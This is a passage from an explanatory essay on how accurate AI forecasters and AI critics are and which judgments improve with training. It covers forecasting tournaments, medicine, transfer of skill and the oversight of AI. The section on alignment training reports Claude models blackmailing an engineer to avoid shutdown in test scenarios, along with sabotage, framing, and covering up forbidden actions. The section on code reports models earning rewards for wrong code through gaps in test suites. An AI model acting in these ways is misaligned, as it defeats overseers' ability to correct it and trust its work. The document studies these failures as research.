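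Sixteen races in one election provide much less evidence than 16 independent events. The superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain most of their lead over the market.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions in the same period. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the choice.

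For questions with listed answers, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A score of −20 for the bots means they typically gave that outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, for example 49 percent instead of 60.

Wilson (2026) published the latest comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1. The ranges for earlier seasons come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer range is an estimate based on the significance level Wilson reports.

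| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but by so little that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points a year earlier.

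The bots showed no clear sign of catching up in the first four seasons, and then most of the gap disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Because the improvement was uneven, a straight line through these six results would be a poor guide to the next one.

In summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots didn't help, because the weaker ones lowered the average, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

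In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because only 21 questions were numerical. The pattern would fit the idea that AI has a larger advantage where data is plentiful.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, as of August 20, 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

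Cup rankings partly reflect how many questions people answer. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard Claude model with news search came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 participants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group, and it beat fewer than half of the others in the group.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. The evidence supports "equals" but not "beats", because no comparison on the same questions has yet shown a clear AI lead over a team of professionals.

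### A plateau or a crossing?

Parity between AI and the best people could mean that AI has reached the irreducible error and stopped improving, or that it is passing them on its way to much greater accuracy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander says that the next year should give a good idea of which is happening, and that we should have a decisive answer within two years.

The summer result is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so a true lead of three points for either side would be too small to detect. To detect a lead that small, Metaculus would need four to five times as many questions, or several seasons of results combined. A single season would be enough to detect a lead of 20 points, like the one the professionals had in 2025.

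If the bots gained a clear lead that grew as models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about these questions. Their evidence would be much stronger than it is now if the gap stayed near zero while several generations of models kept improving at other tasks.

Even a long plateau wouldn't prove that forecasters had reached the irreducible error. A system that starts from market prices and expert commentary may level off near human accuracy because it relies on human judgment. To rule this out, researchers would need to test systems that were trained mainly on outcomes and had no access to market prices.

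The forecasts are a clue that neither team has reached the limit. Two forecasters who made full use of the same information would give the same probabilities. But in spring 2026 the gap between the two teams' scores typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, even though it averaged close to zero. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. So at least one team left some information unused, unless each had found evidence that the other lacked.

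If so, the two teams' combined forecasts might be more accurate than either team's alone. A large gain would show that the professionals had not been close to the irreducible error, regardless of the bots' own scores.

AI may also change what information is available in practice. De Neufville thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that its ability to do research more than makes up for this. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results from the files of Ethiopia's election board. A human forecaster could have done the same with a translator and enough time, but few would have bothered. So a limit estimated from what people usually read may not apply to a system that reads much more.

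### Company earnings

Some financial forecasting tasks look promising on these checks and others look poor. Forecasting a company's earnings looks promising because thousands of companies publish clear figures every three months, and archives go back decades. A forecast also has little effect on the result, since predicting that a company will sell more soft drinks doesn't make people buy them.

Samaya, an AI company, told *Fortune* that it could predict earnings better than Wall Street analysts. Roberts (2026) describes a test of this claim in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*. Samaya forecast earnings per share or revenue for 50 large companies at least a day before each announcement, and *Fortune* compared its forecasts with the analysts' average. Samaya's forecast was closer to the actual result for 40 of the 50 companies.

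For Palantir, a software company, it predicted revenue of $2.30 billion. The analysts predicted $2.18 billion, and the actual figure was $2.31 billion. Its worst miss was on Yum Brands. It predicted earnings of $1.42 a share and the analysts predicted $1.49, but the company earned $1.56.

If Samaya and the analysts had been equally likely to be closer each time, a result of 40 or more out of 50 would happen about once in 84,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because all the results came from one season, when a surprise in the wider economy could have affected many companies at once.

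Some of the wins may also have a simpler explanation. In a typical quarter, about three quarters of large US companies report higher earnings than analysts predicted, partly because companies encourage targets they can beat. Someone who slightly raised every analyst estimate might therefore be closer than the analysts more often than not. *Fortune* didn't compare Samaya with such a rule. As with ForecastBench and the market price, that comparison would show how much the AI system added.

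Samaya's chief executive said that analysts usually won when the company was very large and had attracted a lot of private research, most of which Samaya's training data lacked. This suggests that missing information caused those errors, so fixing them would require new sources rather than more training on the old ones.

### Share prices and trading

An accurate earnings forecast doesn't guarantee a profit. If many traders use the same system, their trades will move the share price before the announcement, as with any other public information. Nobody will then make money from the forecasts, even if they are as accurate as before.

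Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested whether ChatGPT could predict share prices from news headlines. Its ratings of headlines published after its training cutoff predicted later price movements, especially for small companies and bad news. But the profits from trading on those ratings declined as more people adopted language models. McLean and Pontiff found a similar decline in the returns from other stock predictors after publication.

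Live trading has given mixed results. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model made a small profit. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent.

A contest that short can't identify the best trader. Suppose a portfolio beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points. It would take 64 years for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. The contest does show that skill at other tasks didn't protect these models from large losses. LiveTradeBench, a 50-day test of 21 language models on live prices, likewise found that models ranked high for general ability didn't necessarily trade better. Much stronger models have come out since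 both tests.

Founders of AI forecasting companies report far better results. One told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another reported beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them, but neither claim comes with a public trading record. Founders whose systems lost money also have little reason to talk about it at a conference.

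Even if the Kalshi story is true, it fits the argument about competition. The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. A system can also profit without being more accurate than the best people, by checking hundreds of small markets that those people don't have time to look at.

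### Diagnosis

Clinical prediction also combines two kinds of task, diagnosis and prognosis. A diagnosis concerns a patient's present condition, which a biopsy, a scan or later symptoms can often confirm. A prognosis concerns what will happen to the patient, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. The checks therefore predict larger gains from AI training in diagnosis than in prognosis.

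Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

According to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. In both groups, about 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly tested negative. The AI group also needed 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists.

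The trial accounted for filtered feedback. Women whose scans look clear don't have biopsies, so a missed cancer isn't discovered right away. The researchers estimated how many cancers each method had missed by waiting two years and counting those that appeared between screenings.

MASAI showed that AI improved the accuracy of screening in ordinary clinics, where many promising laboratory results fail. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show that AI alone was better than a radiologist.

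Language models can also make diagnoses from written records. Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of nearly 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. At the first stage, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two thirds of cases. Two experienced physicians given the same records did so in about half. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing which ones came from the model.

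This is superhuman judgment in a limited sense. The two physicians aren't the best in the world, and doctors normally see the patient, so they may notice cues that the records leave out. OpenAI has released several generations of better models since o1.

Emergency physicians rarely learn how a case turned out, but a model can learn from text that describes a case from the first symptoms to the confirmed diagnosis. This advantage is smaller where nothing can confirm the diagnosis. In much of psychiatry, for example, the recorded diagnosis is a clinician's opinion, so a model trained on it learns to match clinicians' opinions.

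### Prognosis

AI has made much less progress in predicting suicide. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies of risk factors and found that the factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance, and that predictions hadn't become more accurate in 50 years. Researchers hoped machine learning would do better by combining many weak cues from large sets of health records.

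In a 2025 review in *PLOS Medicine*, Matthew Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide and self-harm, based on more than 35 million medical records. The algorithms were good at identifying people who wouldn't harm themselves, but they classified as low risk more than half of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm. About 6 percent of the people they classified as high risk later died by suicide.

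The 6 percent figure is low partly because suicide is rare. Suppose 50 people in a group of 10,000 will die by suicide. An algorithm identifies 25 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, or about 498 people. Fewer than 5 percent of those it flags will die by suicide, but their risk is nearly ten times the average, so the algorithm does have some predictive value. It still misses half the deaths, and a hospital that acted on its warnings would spend most of its effort on people who weren't going to die by suicide.

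With so many records, a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain the result. Missing information is a more likely explanation. A person's decision may depend on a conversation or a sudden loss that happens long after the last entry in the record, much as Charles's term of online schooling came after the Fragile Families survey. The feedback is also poor, because clinicians try to help patients who seem to be in danger. If they succeed, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and a model trained on it underestimates the importance of the warning signs.

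Some kinds of prognosis are easier. Many diseases develop slowly from causes such as age and earlier illness, which appear in medical records. Delphi-2M, a model described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to estimate the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. It kept much of its accuracy when researchers applied it to 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining.

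Predicting who will respond to a treatment has proved harder. Adam Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained models on data from five trials of schizophrenia drugs. After training on some of the patients in a trial, the models predicted well which of the other patients in that trial would improve. They did no better than chance on patients from a different trial, even when they had trained on several other trials, so what they had learned was mostly specific to each trial.

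## Checking whether skill carries over to untrained tasks

The schizophrenia models showed no transfer, meaning that training on one task did not improve their performance on another. They predicted how patients in one trial would respond but did no better than chance in another trial.

Transfer matters most in domains with poor feedback. Auditors, for example, can't practice on frauds that nobody caught. But if checking ordinary accounts made them better at spotting fraud, they could manage without that practice.

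Even weak transfer could make a large difference to AI, because a model can practice so much. In the invented learning curve from the first section, the learnable part of the error is 0.40/√n, which is 0.04 for a learner with 100 cases. Suppose the learner also practices on a million cases of a related task, each worth a hundredth of a case of the target task. It then has the equivalent of 10,100 cases, and the learnable part falls to about 0.004. This assumes that the related practice helps. If it teaches a habit that fails on the target task, more of it will do harm.

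### Fractionated expertise

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some of a profession's tasks. For example, auditors do worse at judging signs of fraud, and weather forecasters at predicting hail, than at some other parts of their jobs. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced.

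Some skill may still carry over in these examples. An experienced auditor may catch more fraud than someone who has never read a balance sheet. To measure transfer, researchers would have to give the same fraud cases to auditors and to similar people without audit experience.

Kahneman sees fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, as a source of overconfidence. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which supports their confidence. They carry that confidence into long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous, even if their skill doesn't transfer.

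Klein's experts seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge questions outside their field. The two psychologists link this restraint to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

### Chess lessons and schoolwork

Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will improve children's thinking in general. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies that compared pupils who had chess lessons with pupils who didn't. The chess pupils scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general cognitive ability. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen chess pupil would outscore a randomly chosen comparison pupil about 59 percent of the time.

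Most of the comparison groups carried on with their usual lessons. That makes the result hard to interpret, because children who get a new game and a new teacher may try harder for a while, whatever the game is. Sala and Gobet therefore recommended two comparison groups, one that does nothing special and one that learns another activity. When they ran such experiments, with checkers or Go as the other activity, chess brought no clear advantage in mathematical problem solving.

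A large English trial supports the same conclusion. John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to give pupils 30 hours of chess lessons or to continue as normal. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the other pupils. Any excitement about the new activity should have worn off by then, though a small real benefit might have faded too.

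This fits what psychologists know about how people acquire such skills. Chess masters lost most of their memory advantage when the pieces were in random places, even though the board was the same. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits could still repeat only about six letters. Both had learned things useful for one kind of material, such as common chess positions or ways of grouping numbers.

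### Training AI on mathematics and code

Language models might transfer skills between subjects more than people do, since one network handles every subject. Researchers can also test this more cleanly than with schoolchildren, by training copies of a model on different subjects and giving them all the same exams.

The table draws on *REASONING GYM* (2025), *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) and *When Domains Interact* (2026). All five used reinforcement learning, the reward-based training stage described in the first section.

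| Training | Test | Result | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks of one reasoning type | Other tasks of that type | Better for every type | *REASONING GYM* |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics exams | Generally better | *Scaling Behaviors* |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Worse in the largest models | *Scaling Behaviors* |
| Mathematics | Programming | Better | *Stabilizing Knowledge* |
| Programming | Mathematics | Better | *Stabilizing Knowledge* |
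| Puzzles | Mathematics | Better | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Puzzles | Programming | No such benefit | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Any of four subjects | Mathematics | Better | *When Domains Interact* |
| Other subjects | Science | Somewhat better | *When Domains Interact* |
| Other subjects | Logic and puzzles | Little change | *When Domains Interact* |

Skill carries over reliably between similar tasks but inconsistently between subjects. Almost any training seems to improve performance in mathematics, but little except practice on logic puzzles improves performance on them.

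Researchers disagree about why training in mathematics improves programming and vice versa. One explanation is that many programming problems contain algebra or counting. *Stabilizing Knowledge* compared results problem by problem and instead attributes the improvement to better reasoning habits, such as keeping track of earlier steps.

Some of the gains may not be transfer. Early in training, a model learns to present its answers in the form the grader expects, which raises its score on any exam graded that way. *REASONING GYM* attributes part of the rapid early improvement to this. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues ran a control similar to the checkers lessons by training a model with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics exam rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did not work on some other families of models, so they probably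 brought out skills that this model already had.

Whether skill carries over to untrained tasks depends heavily on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every other subject.

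The paper's explanation is that reward training mostly changes which strategy a model chooses. Suppose an untrained model facing a new kind of problem tries algebra 40 percent of the time, working backward 30 percent, checking every possibility 20 percent and drawing a diagram 10 percent. In the simplest version of the theory, training on mathematics keeps the strategies that worked best there, in their original proportions, and removes the rest. If algebra and working backward survive, the model works backward 43 percent of the time (30/70), up from 30 percent. That helps if the new problem requires working backward, but if it requires checking every possibility, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 20 percent to zero.

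To check this, the researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the earlier attempts at the same question, but the model may already have used those strategies occasionally before training. A strategy used 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

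Skills learned by imitation transfer less well than skills learned through reward training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained to imitate worked math solutions often got worse at many other subjects, while reward-trained models transferred much more of their skill. Gemma got worse at every other subject after imitating solutions written by a larger Qwen model. A smaller Qwen model that imitated the same solutions lost less and improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, perhaps because the solutions resembled its own.

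All of these exams have answer keys, so they can't show how much skill carries over to subjects without them. The uneven results are a reason not to assume that it does.

### Training a model to behave well

Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, depends heavily on transfer because developers can't train the model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where transfer failed. Most of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations. In fictional scenarios where the models could act on their own, for example by sending emails, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

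The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios. The researchers generated thousands in which it had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. They then measured how often the retrained model misbehaved in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
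|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior and good ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

(A token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of one.)

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so these conversations look much less like the test than text about similar scenarios does. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much of that text.

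The difference was clearer on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on similar scenarios improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on the audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A company that trained on the test scenarios and checked only those would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

Most of this improvement came from another step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, a model trained on other people's dilemmas instead of its own still misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely better than with no training. The researchers think the rewritten answers worked because they explained why one action was better than another, but say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

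Training on other kinds of material also carried over to untrained tasks. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though few of the stories were related to blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary harmful requests also helped, even though the model never needed the tools, presumably because it made the training conversations more like the settings where the model would later act on its own.

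As with mathematics, the results depend on what the model learned before. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave them identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved broadly, including in areas it hadn't trained on, but the effect was much weaker in other models.

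Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more consistent success. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers had already defined and measured each fault, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that nobody has identified.

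Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

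Lindsey's remark covers a wider range of situations than the experiments do, though it isn't a measurement. Kutasov and colleagues tested three kinds of scenario and ran a finite audit, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they warn that there may be other scenarios in which Claude would do harm. Their results show that alignment training can carry over to situations very different from the training examples, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers can't yet rely on this.

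### Conditional forecasts

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professionals on standard questions, as Wilson's summer results showed. Decision-makers often need answers to other kinds of questions, and testing AI forecasters on those is another way to check whether their skill transfers.

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether unemployment will rise if the central bank raises interest rates in March. If the bank leaves rates alone, nobody can score the forecast, and prediction markets have to refund the bets. When conditions have a 20 percent chance of occurring, four out of five forecasts bring no feedback.

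According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago and found it significantly worse at conditional questions than at standard ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the questions. Experts Alexander interviewed in November thought AI had improved but was still worse than the best superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a new test.

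### Causal forecasts and Freeciv

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a decision maker what an action would cause. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80 percent of the time if the economy is bad and 20 percent of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70 percent chance of being bad the next year, and a good one has a 20 percent chance of turning bad.

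A perfect forecaster who didn't yet know the state of the economy would give these answers:

- if the opposition wins, the chance of a bad economy next year is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60 percent
- if the government wins, it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30 percent

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. The opposition tends to win when things are already going badly, so someone might wrongly conclude that it ruins economies.

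Comparing only cases with the same starting economy removes the illusion. Alexander notes that AI could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but feasible for a model. The method still fails if the list omits an important factor. It is also hard to test, because only one party wins each election, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

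The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build and govern rival countries. Unlike history, a game can start again from a saved position.

1. The researchers save a game partway through.
2. They make a copy that differs in exactly one respect, for example that one country has declared war.
3. They play both versions many times, since chance and the players' choices lead to different endings.
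4. They compare how often an outcome occurs in each version, and score the AI's forecast of the difference.

If the country collapses in 300 of 1,000 games with the war and 200 of 1,000 without it, the war raised the risk by 10 percentage points. That result can then be used to correct a model that predicted 30 points.

The institute can use the same game to ask standard, conditional and causal questions, and measure how much accuracy drops from one kind to the next. Alexander expects the game to be easier to forecast than the real world but sees no obvious reason why the size of the drop should differ. That assumes the drop transfers, but causal questions could be relatively harder outside the game, because real elections depend on many things that nobody wrote down, while a game records every factor that affects it. A model that does badly in Freeciv probably isn't ready to advise governments,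 but a good result would be weaker evidence that it is ready.

### Forecasting AI itself

People who forecast AI progress get plenty of feedback, since benchmark scores and company revenues come out every few months. Even so, people who forecast other subjects well have done poorly at forecasting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

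| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

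Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's.

Forecasters' most striking miss was on the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind around 2054. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of the year. That September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

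A 5 percent forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, but a single bad score proves little, because one in 20 such events should happen. Some experts told Alexander they weren't convinced there was a problem. The other misses in the table make bad luck a less likely explanation, though they aren't independent, because if AI moves faster than expected, forecasts of both test scores and revenue will be too low. Forecasters got some things right, including that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

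The forecasters' usual method may have misled them. The Good Judgment Project taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in the 26 years since the prizes began, which implies about a 4 percent chance of a solution in any given year, close to the forecast of 5 percent. Starting from past rates works well when the future resembles the past, but AI's abilities were changing too quickly for those rates to be a good guide.

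Todd blames his own errors on something similar. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. He also misread test scores. On the kind of curve they follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so small early gains can come shortly before large ones. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

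## Judging which oversight tasks more training will improve

Overseeing an AI system involves both reviewing the work it has done and forecasting what it will do next. The table applies the checks described earlier to six oversight judgments. The last column gives the predicted improvement in each judgment from more training, for either a person or an AI model that helps people oversee other models.

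| Judgment | What could show who was right | How soon | Match between training cases and real ones | Likely effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Close, once someone has stated the question formally | Large gains |
| Does this code have a fault? | Software tests, then failures in use | Seconds for tests, up to years for failures | Close for faults that tests can trigger | Large gains on those faults, smaller on the rest |
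| Is this long report accurate? | Its sources, repeated calculations, later corrections | Hours to years | Uncertain, because many known errors are planted | Gains on contradictions and miscalculations, less on omissions |
| Will this research plan pay off? | The results, if someone carries it out | Weeks to years, or at once from archives | Partial, because failed plans rarely get published | Moderate gains on narrow comparisons |
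| How will a new model behave once released? | Records of its use | Days for common behavior, perhaps never for rare harm | Poor if the model behaves differently in tests | Gains for common behavior, little for rare harm |
| Do a model's stated values guide its conduct? | Its conduct in many situations, which never quite settles the question | Never fully | Poor, because the only confirmed cases are artificial | The smallest gains |

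### Proofs and code

When a proof checker verifies the logic, overseers only have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original. In *FormalRx* (2026), a language model started from 17,000 correct translations into a formal language and wrote about 70,000 subtly wrong ones. About 56,000 of these still compiled, meaning the software accepted them as well-formed statements, so compiling does not show that a translation is correct. *FormalRx* turned 52,521 of the mistranslations into labeled examples for a model that looks for such errors.

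Tests give quick feedback on code, but faulty programs can pass them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), people examined tests that a model had written. When a faulty program passed, it was usually because the tests didn't cover the whole problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that close to half of the rewards that models earned through natural gaps in a set of tests went to wrong code.

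*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a faulty check depends less on how often it is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. A test suite that passes 5 percent of wrong programs at random will mostly slow learning. A suite that passes every program that uses a certain trick may do more harm, even though few programs use the trick at first, because training will make the trick common.

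Some faults that tests miss show up later, when people use the program. This feedback is incomplete because it includes only faults that users have triggered.

### AI critics and planted errors

No program can check a whole report the way a proof checker checks a proof, so researchers often plant errors in a report to measure how well AI critics find them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples. One changes a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times in a paper's introduction, so that it contradicts the results. Another makes a paper say that its researchers trained and tested a model on the same data, when they had used separate data for each.

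Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some measures might be unreported. Noticing an omission requires knowledge of what the paper should have contained, while a critic can spot a contradiction by comparing two passages.

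GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in that run, and Litvak didn't check whether its comments on anything besides the planted errors were right. A critic that objected to every sentence would find most planted errors, so the number found is, on its own, a poor measure of judgment.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also measured false alarms. Its critic, built on GPT-5, read 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers and flagged at least one mistake in 99 percent of them. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent, most of them minor. In a separate test, the critic found 60 percent of 90 planted errors. The 83 percent figure doesn't cover passages the critic didn't flag, just as the personnel manager's records didn't cover applicants the company didn't hire.

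### How natural errors differ from planted ones

Planted errors have exact labels, because whoever planted them knows where they are. But a critic's score depends on which errors the researchers chose to plant. Suppose a critic finds 90 percent of miscalculations and 10 percent of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it finds half the errors. If natural errors are four-fifths omissions and one-fifth miscalculations, it will find only 26 percent of natural errors. Litvak points out that nobody knows the real proportions.

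Natural errors can be harder to catch than planted ones even when the two look the same. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication and sudoku problems. Some solutions contained a planted error, followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. One model recognized 83 percent of planted multiplication errors but only 20 percent of the natural errors made by a model of the same kind. Yet the planting procedure could exactly reproduce 99 percent of a sample of those natural errors.

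The difference lay in where the errors occurred. Wu and colleagues planted errors at random places, whereas a model presumably makes its own errors where it mistakes a wrong step for a right one, which is also where it is least likely to detect them. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

A commercial system showed a similar gap. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied software that answers questions about a database and withholds answers its checks flag as doubtful. The checks caught 70 to 100 percent of the faults the researchers planted in correct answers, but the software withheld only 44 percent of the answers that were wrong to begin with.

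Critics therefore also need testing on natural errors, such as those that led to published corrections and retractions. These include only errors that somebody found, so planted errors remain useful for testing critics on the kinds that people rarely catch.

### Debate between models

An overseer who can't find errors alone might do better after hearing two models argue. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

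Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The scores gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong ones. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic judges answers better than the weaker model does and the weaker model treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through that one input, which is much easier than judging the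 whole program.

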